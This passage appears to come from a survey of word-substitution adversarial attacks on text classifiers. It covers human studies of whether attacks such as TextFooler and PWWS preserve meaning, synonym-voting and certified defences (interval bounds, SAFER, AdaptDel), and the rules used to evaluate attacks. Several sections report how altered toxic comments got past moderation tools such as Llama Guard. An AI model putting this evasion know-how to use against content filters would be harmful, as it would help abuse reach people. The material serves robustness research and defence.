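Readers may also accept synonyms more readily in some texts than in others, and this could matter more. Suppose they would accept 48% of swaps in half of the texts and none in the other half. The average is still 24%, but now 11.5% of two-swap attacks and 5.5% of three-swap attacks are valid, twice and four times the figures above. If readers always accepted either all the swaps in a text or none, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The true figure for TextFooler could therefore be several times 4%. Even in that extreme case, roughly three quarters of the attacks would not meet the standard their designers set.

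### Right word, wrong sense

When Hauser and colleagues showed readers pairs of words without any context, PWWS and TextFooler received similar ratings, 3.83 and 3.88 out of 7 respectively. In context, TextFooler's rating fell to 3.47 and PWWS's to 2.70. Apparently many of the words that PWWS takes from the WordNet dictionary are real synonyms but wrong for the sentence.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced this to how PWWS uses WordNet, a dictionary that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms for all senses, so it allows "I highly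 urge it" as a rewrite of the first sentence.

One study examined 26,600 swaps from 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, using a program to identify the sense of each original word. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the original word. A further 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

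The software that made these decisions makes mistakes. A synonym from a neighbouring sense may sometimes be acceptable, and Chiang and Lee note that one from the right sense can still fit poorly with the surrounding words. But readers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps in context, so the dictionary check does not seem too strict.

The other sources of candidates were worse. For words that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee collected the 30 nearest neighbours in its word vectors. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, about one was a synonym in a wrong sense, one or two were other forms of the same word, and 27 were none of these. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer right-sense synonyms and occasionally included an antonym.

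The quality of the substitutions then depends on the filters, which Chiang and Lee also tested. They measured how well word similarity ranks right-sense synonyms above other candidates, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms, and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours swaps like "recommends" for "recommend", which are usually ungrammatical.

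Sentence similarity was hardly better. After Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave scores of roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their minimum score at only about 0.85 or less. Antonym substitutions scored about the same as synonym substitutions. To test grammar checking, they introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 correct news texts, but LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per text.

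Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduces no grammatical errors, but they counted only the errors that LanguageTool can find, and Chiang and Lee saw many wrong verb forms in its output. Its filters also reject good swaps, because readers in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted some with much lower similarity than 0.9. TFAdjusted's success rate of 5% to 15% therefore measures how often one greedy search succeeds behind filters that let through some bad swaps and reject some good ones. The share of texts whose classification could be changed by some meaning-preserving swap might be higher or lower.

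Hauser and colleagues found another flaw in TextFooler. After each swap, it compared the new version with the previous one rather than the original, so the text could gradually drift. When they made it compare each version with the original, using the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

### The label survives more often than the meaning

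Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys. Their 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, which came from three collections of film and service reviews and from nine attacks on classifiers trained on those reviews. First, each participant read five altered and five untouched reviews, one at a time and without the originals for comparison, and said whether each was positive or negative. They gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the untouched ones. Because readers disagree with some of a dataset's labels even when the text is untouched, an attack could be expected to reach about 89% at most.

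The nine attacks differed widely in how often readers gave their texts the original label. The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for untouched reviews, and three other attacks did equally well. It was 74.8% for PWWS and 71.1% for BERT-Attack. For BAE and CLARE, which both take their words from a language model, it was 55.4%, barely above chance. When a text from BAE changes a classifier's label, it often changes the label people give as well.

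Later in the questionnaire, the participants compared altered reviews with their originals and rated whether each had kept its meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). TextFooler averaged 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost", and the average over all nine attacks was 2.11. So the same participants, judging texts from the same collection, found that TextFooler often lost the meaning even though it nearly always kept the label.

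This resolves most of the apparent clash with Hauser and colleagues. A reader who meets "some clever smithereens" can still tell that the reviewer was lukewarm, because the rest of the review makes that clear. A review contains many clues to its verdict, so a reader can still recognize the verdict after an attack garbles several of them. Whole reviews contain even more clues. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people rate the sentiment of altered IMDB reviews, and 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the original sentiment.

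| Study | What readers saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Altered IMDB review alone | Sentiment, 1 to 5 | 93% keep the label |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered short review alone | Positive or negative | 85.9% get the original label (untouched: 88.78%) |
| Morris and colleagues | Both versions, changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserve meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
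| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both versions | Whether the meaning survives | 2.47 out of 4 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 11-word fragments, changed word highlighted | Whether the change preserves meaning | 24% of swaps accepted; about 4% of attacks by calculation |

Similarity ratings also depend on how the question is worded and how much text raters see. Morris and colleagues warn against Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. Hauser and colleagues add that people reading two long documents won't bother to look for a few changed words. Their own design has the opposite bias, since highlighting a word in an 11-word fragment can make it look more important than it would in a full review.

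Workers can also simply misunderstand the question. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the context. They also included test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" and rejected workers who gave strange answers to them.

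Some studies were more lenient. In *PromptRobust* (2023), which tests altered instructions to language models, five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and judged at least 85% acceptable. But the researchers had tuned each attack to preserve meaning, and some attacks changed letters instead of words. None of these teams reports asking readers the question in two different wordings about the same texts, so nobody knows how much of the spread in results comes from the wording alone.

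How much meaning a substitution must preserve depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to show that a classifier has made a mistake only needs the correct label to stay the same, and with TextFooler it mostly does. Showing that a classifier fails on synonyms requires replacements that are synonyms, and most of TextFooler's aren't. An attacker with a message to deliver must preserve more than the label but doesn't need exact synonyms. An advertisement that is still spam but garbles the product's name is useless to the spammer. Researchers can't determine from sentiment reviews how often substitutions ruin a message in this way.

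### What readers notice

To test whether readers would suspect altered text, Morris and colleagues showed people short film reviews, half of them altered by TextFooler, and asked which were real. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the untouched ones to be computer-altered. When TFAdjusted made the alterations instead, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

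Dyrmishi and colleagues got similar results with nine attacks. Participants flagged 60.3% of altered texts, compared with 21.4% of untouched ones. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% for an improved version of the genetic algorithm to 68.5% for PSO, which searches with a simulated swarm. TextFooler was among the best at keeping the label, but participants flagged 61.5% of its texts, which is close to the average. Readers who flagged a text could pick out 45% of the changed words without knowing how many there were.

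Unclear meaning seems to explain much of the suspicion. Participants flagged 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they called "not clear" and only 25.5% of those they called "very clear", which is not much above the rate for untouched text. They were less likely to flag a text if they thought it broke grammatical rules, perhaps because they expect human writers to make such mistakes.

Readers in both surveys were told that a computer had altered some of the texts, and about half of what they read was altered. Ordinary readers get no such warning. The figures are also weak evidence of whether a suspicious moderator would be a useful defence. If an attacker altered 100 out of 10,000 reviews, a moderator with the flagging rates found by Dyrmishi and colleagues would flag about 60 of the altered reviews and more than 2,100 of the 9,900 unaltered ones.

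People can't easily do better than programs when both must replace words one for one. Mozes and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a sentiment classifier by changing single words in reviews while trying to keep the text natural and its meaning intact. In most comparisons, other readers rated the results no more natural than machine-made attacks. Only 58% of the successful handmade attacks kept their sentiment. The workers may have got tired, since the task took almost two hours on average, but some of the awkwardness probably comes from the one-for-one rule.

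### What strict filtering leaves behind

Defenders of these tests can accept all of this and still argue that a classifier has a real weakness if it fails on the texts that remain after people remove the invalid ones.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the Adversarial GLUE benchmark this way. They applied 14 attack methods to five standard language-understanding tasks and had five annotators check the output. At least four of the five annotators gave the original label to only about 10% of the generated examples. Models still did badly on the final benchmark. ELECTRA, a strong language model at the time, averaged 41.69, down from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks.

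That is good evidence that valid failures exist, but weak evidence about word swaps in particular. Only about a quarter of the 4,978 test items come from plain word substitution, and the rest include typos, rearranged sentences, added distractions and examples written by people. Wang and colleagues also kept only the machine-made examples that fooled all three of the models they used to build the set, so a low score doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on ordinary text.

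On toxic language, filtering removes much less. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 variants of published attacks on toxicity detectors and collected 936,742 altered comments that had passed as harmless. Almost half were duplicates. Software then removed texts with poor grammar, unnatural texts and texts that were no longer toxic, which left 264,672, or 56% of the unique ones. People checked a sample of 200 at each stage:

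| Stage | Texts | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| After all filters | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

Even the raw output did well here compared with the sentiment surveys, again partly because of what the annotators were asked. They judged whether a text was toxic, not whether it kept its original meaning. They counted it as natural if a person could plausibly have written it, "internet language" included. In one example that Zhu and colleagues class as good, "imbecile" becomes "knucklehead" but the "an" before it stays. The new wording is milder and the article is wrong, but it is still an insult. One of their bad examples turned "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks".

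Some of the filtered comments got past real moderation tools that weren't used to make them. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of those derived from Wikipedia discussions and 36% of those derived from tweets. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, missed 77% and 67% respectively, while NeMo Guardrails, the best system in the test, missed 9% and 7%. Detectors also miss some unaltered abuse, so the attack didn't cause all of these misses, but Zhu and colleagues report that the miss rates rose after the changes. Many of the attacks also edit single characters, and the results don't separate the effects of those edits from the effects of word swaps.

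The reply therefore answers the claim that the weakness is an illusion, but it doesn't justify the published success rates. Estimates of the share of adversarial examples that should be discarded vary with the attack and the standard applied. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) puts the figure at up to 70%. Some researchers have stopped using word swaps for this reason. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used character edits instead to train a text encoder to withstand attacks, citing among other evidence a 2023 study in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the meaning.

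### Defending with random synonyms

Hauser and colleagues suspected that many attacks work by giving the classifier words that are rare in its training data. The median word that TextFooler replaced occurs 736 times in the AG News training data, and the median replacement occurs 18 times. If unfamiliarity is the problem, training the classifier on such words should help.

Their defence has two steps. During training, a program finds the words in each text that matter most to the model and replaces up to 40% of the words with random neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, favouring more distant neighbours. The model trains on both the original and altered texts. After training, when the classifier receives a text, the program makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random (excluding function words), and adds up the model's scores for the copies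 to decide the label. An attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacement is likely to replace some of them.

| | TextFooler's success, AG News | TextFooler's success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| With random synonyms in training | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| With voting as well | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on untouched text fell by less than one percentage point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, after Hauser and colleagues had restricted both attacks to words with a similarity of at least 0.5.

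In the last row, TextFooler attacked the classifier without the voting step, and the vote then corrected most of the texts that had fooled the classifier. A real attacker would query the whole system, including the vote, and could search for texts that survive it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the search to remain difficult because the random replacements would make the feedback noisier, but they didn't test this. The defender also used the attacker's similarity threshold to choose the random words. The experiment does show that training on similar text, without running any attack, removes a large part of the problem, which would be surprising if the attacks had exposed a deep failure to understand language.

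### Language models as writers and judges

Most of the failures above come from crude lists of candidate words, and a large language model can pick a synonym that suits the context. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) still ranks words by importance and replaces the important ones, as is usual, but uses language models to supply the synonyms. Human raters and GPT-4 both preferred the results to those of older attacks by a clear margin. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has language models collaborate on writing the altered text to attack other language models. Under its definition, an attack still succeeds only if the original meaning survives.

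Newer attacks don't necessarily preserve meaning or sound natural more often. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a program that replaces or deletes words, taking its replacements from a fill-in-the-blank model like BERT. It scored well on automatic measures, but human raters found that 7% of its texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the rated texts came from attacks on a classifier that had already been trained on altered text, which probably made more drastic changes necessary.

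*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks that can see only the model's predicted label. These attacks swap words at random until the label flips, then repair the text. Ten volunteers labelled the altered texts. Depending on the attack, they gave the original label to 63–70% of the short film reviews and 64–91% of the IMDB reviews. Attacks that assume more realistic access thus seem to change the label readers give more often than TextFooler does, at least on short texts, though the readers and samples differed.

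Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. It gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the altered short reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. These results are close to the volunteers' on a similar sample. They also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood the altered text, and its answer was yes for 28% to 38% of the short reviews and 10% to 16% of the news items. There is no matching figure for unaltered text, so the substitutions may not account for all of the reported difficulty.

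A judge of this kind is cheap enough to check every altered text, unlike human raters. But it is also a language model, and swapped words can cause it to make mistakes. In the same paper, the attacks flipped a smaller GPT-4o model's answers on 72% of short reviews, so when the judge gives an altered text a different label, either the meaning has changed or the attack has also worked on the judge. Judges can also be too lenient. *YESciEval* (2025) had Llama 8B, a small open model, grade deliberately damaged scientific answers, and it gave them overly high marks, sometimes after inventing its own criteria.

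## What a fixed set of substitutions makes it possible to prove and compare

If researchers had a list of substitutes that every reader accepted, they could prove that no permitted rewrite of a given text fools a classifier, and they could compare attacks or defences under identical rules. Neither is possible when an attacker may write anything. Many researchers also see a fixed list as the natural place to start, since a classifier that fails on a few synonyms is unlikely to withstand an attacker without such limits. These arguments don't require a realistic attacker, and they depend only partly on the quality of the lists now in use.

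### Fixing the target

Jia and colleagues adapted the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues so that each word's list of substitutes is fixed from the start. They also ruled out replacing the same word repeatedly, which had let the text drift further from the original each time. Each word has at most eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. They use a language model to remove any substitute that would make the original text much less probable.

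A median IMDB review has 10³¹ permitted versions. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 10¹⁷ years, so a proof has to cover every version without checking each one individually.

One shortcut would be to give neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping them couldn't change the classifier's output. Jia and colleagues found that this loses too much information. Chains of neighbours linked 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

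### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, a method from research on image classifiers, replaces each number inside the network with a range guaranteed to contain it, whichever permitted words the attacker picks. It computes these ranges layer by layer, up to the final score. If the whole range for the final score is on the correct side of the threshold, no permitted choice of words can change the label.

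In an invented example, one position in a review may hold "great", "good" or "fine". Each word has a vector of two numbers, a and b, and the classifier labels the review positive if the score 2a − b + 1 is above zero.

| Word | Vector (a, b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| great | (3, 2) | 5 |
| good | (2, 1) | 4 |
| fine | (1, 0) | 3 |

1. Take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. Here a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 2. Together the two ranges form a rectangle that contains all three words.
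2. Find the lowest score in the rectangle. The weight of a is positive, so use its smallest value, 1. The weight of b is negative, so use its largest value, 2. The result is 2 × 1 − 2 + 1 = 1.
3. Find the highest score in the same way, which is 2 × 3 − 0 + 1 = 7.
4. Compare the range with the threshold. Everything from 1 to 7 is above zero, so the label stays positive whichever word the attacker chooses.

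The lower bound is pessimistic because it allows for a word at (1, 2), where none exists. The lowest score of any real candidate is 3. If the constant in the score were −1 instead of +1, the three words would score 3, 2 and 1, all still positive, but the lower bound would be −1. The method would then fail to certify a safe position, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

The same rule works for any linear layer. If the inputs lie between ℓ and u, and the layer has weights w and a constant c, then the output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

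μ = ½ w·(ℓ + u) + c and r = ½ |w|·(u − ℓ)

In the example, μ is 4 and r is 3. Functions that never decrease are easier still, because the program can apply them directly to both ends of the range. Jia and colleagues worked out further rules for the multiplications and averages inside more complex networks. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, not the number of versions. A review with 200 positions and three candidates for each has about 10⁹⁵ versions, but the program needs only 200 boxes.

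In an ordinary network, the pessimism builds up from layer to layer until the ranges are useless. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight ranges, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is the upper bound that the ranges give, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training begins with the boxes shrunk to a point and widens them gradually. The network also learns to transform the word vectors so that the boxes fit them more tightly. The three invented words, for example, lie on a diagonal line, so most of the rectangle around them is empty. If training turned that line parallel to one of the axes, the rectangle would shrink to the line, and the lower bound would match the lowest real score. Without the learned transformation, Jia and colleagues could not get certified accuracy above 52.2%.

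They tested the method on 1,000 IMDB reviews. These are the results for convolutional networks, the type that did best:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, and certified accuracy is a lower limit because the ranges are pessimistic. For the network in the last row, the true figure must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. No attack on open-ended rewriting can establish both limits, because nobody can say which rewrites it has left untried. Certification was also faster, taking five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

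Adding altered copies to the training data helped much less, because four random copies of each review are a tiny sample of the permitted versions. The network remained vulnerable to attacks that change many words at once. Training with interval bounds almost eliminated that vulnerability, and the genetic attack then either succeeded with a couple of swaps or failed.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) applied the same technique to text at about the same time in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, but they capped the number of changes. If an attacker may make only three swaps, a separate box for every word is far too loose, because it allows every word to be swapped at once. Huang and colleagues instead used a tighter shape built from the versions of the text with a single change.

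### What the guarantee costs

Certified training makes the network more stable but less accurate. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training. The test set attack, which submits reviews without changing them, would therefore succeed on 19% of reviews instead of 11%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of incoming reviews comes from an attacker who uses the permitted swaps, the two networks get these percentages right:

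ordinary: 89(1 − p) + 8p

certified: 81(1 − p) + 75p

They are equal when p is about 0.11, so if all errors are equally bad, the certified network is the better choice only when more than about one review in nine is an attack of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for image classifiers, in which one defended model did better than the undefended one when attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

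### Certificates from a vote

Interval bounds require a network trained for the purpose, and they get looser in networks with long chains of computation. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a pool of related words, has the classifier label every copy, and returns the majority label. The voting defence of Hauser and colleagues works in much the same way, but without a proof.

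The proof rests on how far the pools overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", and the two words have pools of 100 words with 95 in common. Then 95% of the random choices for that position are equally likely under either version, and only the other 5% can affect the vote. If the text has four such words, the overlap is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the attacker can shift any label's share of the vote by at most 19 percentage points. Ye and colleagues certify the text if

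g(y) − g(y′) > 2(1 − q₁q₂…q_L)

Here g(y) is the correct label's share of the vote and g(y′) is the runner-up's. Each q is the smallest overlap between a word's pool and the pool of any of its synonyms. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.37, so with only two labels the correct one needs about 69% of the vote.

With forty such words, the overlap would drop to 13%, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough for a certificate. Long reviews can still get one because many pools are identical. The program builds the pools from chains of synonyms, and all the words in a chain of up to 100 share one pool, so swapping one of these words for another doesn't affect the vote.

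Certified accuracy depends heavily on the size of the pools. On IMDB, a convolutional network's certified accuracy was 65.6% with pools of at most 20 words and 81.2% at 100 words, with almost no loss of accuracy on untouched reviews at the larger size. At 1,000 words, the random replacements scrambled the text so badly that even accuracy on untouched reviews fell to 67.5%.

The method requires only the classifier's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could apply it to BERT. They certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, whereas TextFooler had cut the accuracy of an unprotected BERT from 91% to 20.1%. Their certificates are statistical because the program estimates the vote from a sample, but the user can limit the risk of a false certificate to a small value such as 1%.

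*AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues (a different Huang), doesn't use a word list. It makes copies of the text by deleting words at random, typically 90% of them or more, and again takes a vote. Suppose an attacker replaces three words with any others. At a deletion rate of 90%, all three are deleted in 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, and those copies are the same as they would be without the attack. The correct label can therefore lose at most 27 percentage points of the vote. If it had 95%, it keeps at least 68% and still wins. The same reasoning covers inserted and deleted words.

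The deletion rate also limits how many word replacements can be certified. At a fixed rate of 90%, even a unanimous vote between two labels can't certify more than six, because 0.9⁷ is below one half. Higher rates raise this limit but leave the classifier less to read. Huang and colleagues therefore let the rate rise with the length of the text, since a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. With their settings for spam, about 23 words survive on average whether an email has 230 words, which is typical, or 460. A varying rate makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts words also changes the rate.

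On SpamAssassin, a public collection of emails, the classifier labelled 97.7% of untouched messages correctly, compared with 98.0% without the vote. The average certificate covered 6.25 edits, or 12.35 in a variant that tunes the rate separately for each range of lengths. On IMDB, the average was 2.86 edits, and accuracy on untouched reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.0%.

The word-list certificates and the edit certificates protect against different attackers. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word that has a substitute, but only to a listed neighbour. Huang and colleagues allow any word, including misspellings and nonsense, but only in a few places. In Huang and colleagues' tests, TextFooler cut the AdaptDel classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 86% to 48.5%, because the attack can change more words than the edit certificates cover.

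### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for word substitution covers only the listed words. If a reviewer writes an unlisted word such as "snoozefest" or "terr1ble", the proof no longer applies. Ye and colleagues leave such "out-of-list" attacks to future work, but they mention a naive remedy of adding a symbol for unknown words to every synonym list.

Jia and colleagues accept the objection and call this kind of robustness "a necessary (but not sufficient) property" of models that understand language. The same argument partly applies to security, because an attacker who can write anything can also use synonyms, so a classifier that fails on the listed swaps is vulnerable to that attacker too. A certificate rules out only this method of attack. Its value depends on whether attackers would have used those swaps and whether they can easily find another method, which the proof does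 not establish.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that certificates do not yet make a model secure. They mostly have numerical changes to images in mind, but their main point applies equally to text. A certificate guarantees that the label is the same throughout a neighbourhood, but that label may be wrong. They describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence, so every one of its answers gets a certificate.

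In experiments, certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers. About half of IMDB's reviews are positive, so the constant classifier would score around 50%, which is a useful baseline for the 74.2% in the table above.

A deployed spam filter classifies messages without their true labels. Suppose a spammer rewords an advertisement, and the filter lets it through with a certificate that six more edits wouldn't change the verdict. The certificate is correct but doesn't help the recipient. A useful guarantee has to start from the original advertisement. If the filter would have caught the original with a certificate for six edits, it will also catch every version within six edits of it. But the filter receives only the reworded version, and a spammer who writes each message from scratch has no original. High certified accuracy on a test set is still useful to the filter's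 owner if attackers start from texts like those in the test set and stay within the permitted changes.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They concede that partial protection is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They want researchers to study whether users actually respond this way.

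### The same rules for two search methods

When a new attack changes both the rules and the search method, you can't tell from its success rate which change helped. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic algorithm, but TextFooler's search wasn't necessarily better, because its rules were also looser. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler required a similarity of only 0.5 between swapped words, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

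Morris and colleagues separated the two by running both searches under TextFooler's rules and again under their own strict rules. They attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews.

| Rules | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Strict | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 27 |
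| Strict | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm finds more successful attacks under both sets of rules, which reverses the published ranking. The gap under strict rules is only about a dozen reviews, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the larger gap under loose rules is in the same direction. The choice of rules affects the success rate far more than the choice of search. Tightening the rules lowered the greedy search's success rate by 80 points, while switching searches changed the success rate by at most four points.

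The genetic algorithm also sent over forty times as many queries. On a site that bans users after a few rejected posts, the greedy search could well be more dangerous. A full comparison therefore has to fix the number of queries as well as the permitted words.

Comparisons of defences have the same problem. If one list of substitutes contains another, no classifier can have a higher robust accuracy on the longer list than on the shorter one, so a defence can look better because it was tested on a shorter list. Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 74.2% for their convolutional network, and Ye and colleagues reported 81.16% for theirs in *SAFER*, an apparent gain of seven points. But when Ye and colleagues tested the older method on their own synonym lists, it scored 79.74%, which reduced the gain to 1.4 points. On a second dataset, from Amazon, the difference under equal rules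 was much larger, 24.92% against 14.00%.

Fixed rules also let researchers spot faulty evaluations. An attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less, so a defence should never look stronger against the freer attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete, for instance because the attack program got stuck. This check requires explicit rules because researchers must know which attacker has more freedom.

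### When the list is a bad one

If a list of allowed substitutions lets "riveting" become "baffling", every laboratory that uses it will get comparable scores that measure the wrong thing. This is a serious worry for the certificates of Jia and colleagues, who took their substitutions from the genetic attack because its designers found that people still gave the altered texts their original labels. The attack did poorly when Morris and colleagues asked readers whether it preserved meaning, though Jia and colleagues' ban on repeated swaps should reduce the drift.

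Unsuitable words in the substitution set do more harm to attack results than to proofs. They inflate an attack's success rate, because some of the "errors" counted are really correct answers. A certificate covers every word in the set, so it still holds for the good substitutes when bad ones are mixed in. However, the model then has to treat some words alike even though their differences matter, which may explain part of the accuracy that certified networks lose on ordinary reviews. If the set leaves out good substitutes, an attack will understate the model's weakness, and a certificate won't cover the missing words.

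A certificate for edits guarantees that a classifier's label stays the same, even when an edit changes the correct label. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" is a single edit, and it reverses the meaning. A classifier that labels the original sentence correctly and is certified for one edit will therefore mislabel the new one. One "not" seldom changes the overall verdict of a long review, so the problem mainly affects short texts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

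Researchers can also repeat a comparison with better lists of substitutions, as Morris and colleagues did. The genetic algorithm beat the other search method both under rules that readers found too loose and under rules they found acceptable. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of searches against one model, and a ranking of defences might not hold up as well when the list changes.

### The simplest version of a harder problem

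One of Jia and colleagues' examples is a review that begins "I've finally found a movie worse than". An ordinarily trained network labelled it negative. When the genetic attack changed "found" to "discovered", the network labelled it positive.

Much of the case for bounded sets outside security rests on failures of this kind. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019) treats small changes that fool a classifier as a proof of concept, showing that any system whose safety depends on the classifier never making obvious mistakes is unsafe, whether or not anybody would attack it that way. Similarly, the speaker in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that a picture of a cat that a classifier takes for guacamole threatens no one but shows how easily machine-learning models go wrong in settings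 that matter.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on this to argue for studying precisely defined problems. They write that after a decade of work, image classifiers still lack reliable protection even against changes of a few shades per pixel. If researchers can't make progress on a problem with such clear rules, they argue, there is little hope for vaguer and larger ones. Precise rules also let researchers measure progress and build on each other's results. Rando and colleagues consider research on realistic attacks equally legitimate, but want every paper to state whether it aims at security or scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly.

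The argument assumes that a solution to the small problem will help with the large one. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally had the same hope for image research. They meant small pixel changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution would carry over to other problems. The best defences optimised the test measure directly, and they did not carry over to other kinds of change. Training with interval bounds also optimises its own measure directly, so its benefits may not carry over either. Whether robustness to word swaps helps against other attacks on text has to be tested separately.

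Even the toy problem was hard to evaluate. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences for image classifiers that later proved weaker than reported. Critics exposed the weaknesses by searching more thoroughly among the changes already permitted. Finding the worst permitted change is in general computationally intractable. Jia and colleagues describe a similar case for text, in which other researchers had trained a model to resist changes to single characters. Those researchers used a fast attack in training because a thorough one would have taken too long, and a search that used more computation still fooled the model.

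Supporters of bounded sets can reply that fixed rules made it possible to show that the 18 defences failed. The designers had stated exactly which changes their models would withstand, and critics found permitted changes that broke them. If an attacker may do anything "reasonable", the designer of a broken defence can always object that the attack was unfair. Certificates also end the cycle of defence and attack for the changes they cover, since no search can find a counterexample to a valid proof. Neither argument shows that the rules permitted the right changes.

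*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that researchers also like small changes because a single short equation defines the problem and they don't need to know anything about the application. This is less true of text, where researchers have to choose word vectors, thresholds and a language model to define the set of substitutions, and each choice affects the scores.

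Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, writes in his own note to their paper that research on small changes is useful basic science if it shows how deep networks work and where they fall short, and that it may later matter for security.

For text, the simplest problem may already be solved. In 2020, Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, within four points of an unprotected BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, but their best certified accuracy on the Amazon data was below 25%. Where certified accuracy is already high, a further gain on the same list of substitutions is a weak reason for more research unless it also helps with texts that the list leaves out.

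## Attack experiments on spam, hate-speech and fake-review filters

Most of the figures so far come from film reviews, business reviews and news items, which few people have a reason to disguise. The critics' claim is about filters that people want to get past. Chen and colleagues argue that these people care about delivering their message, not about hiding their changes. In 2022 they tested the critics' claim by assembling ten datasets, named Advbench (unrelated to AdvBench, a later list of harmful requests to chat models), and attacking a classifier trained on each.

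### Advbench and ROCKET

Advbench has two datasets for each of five tasks:

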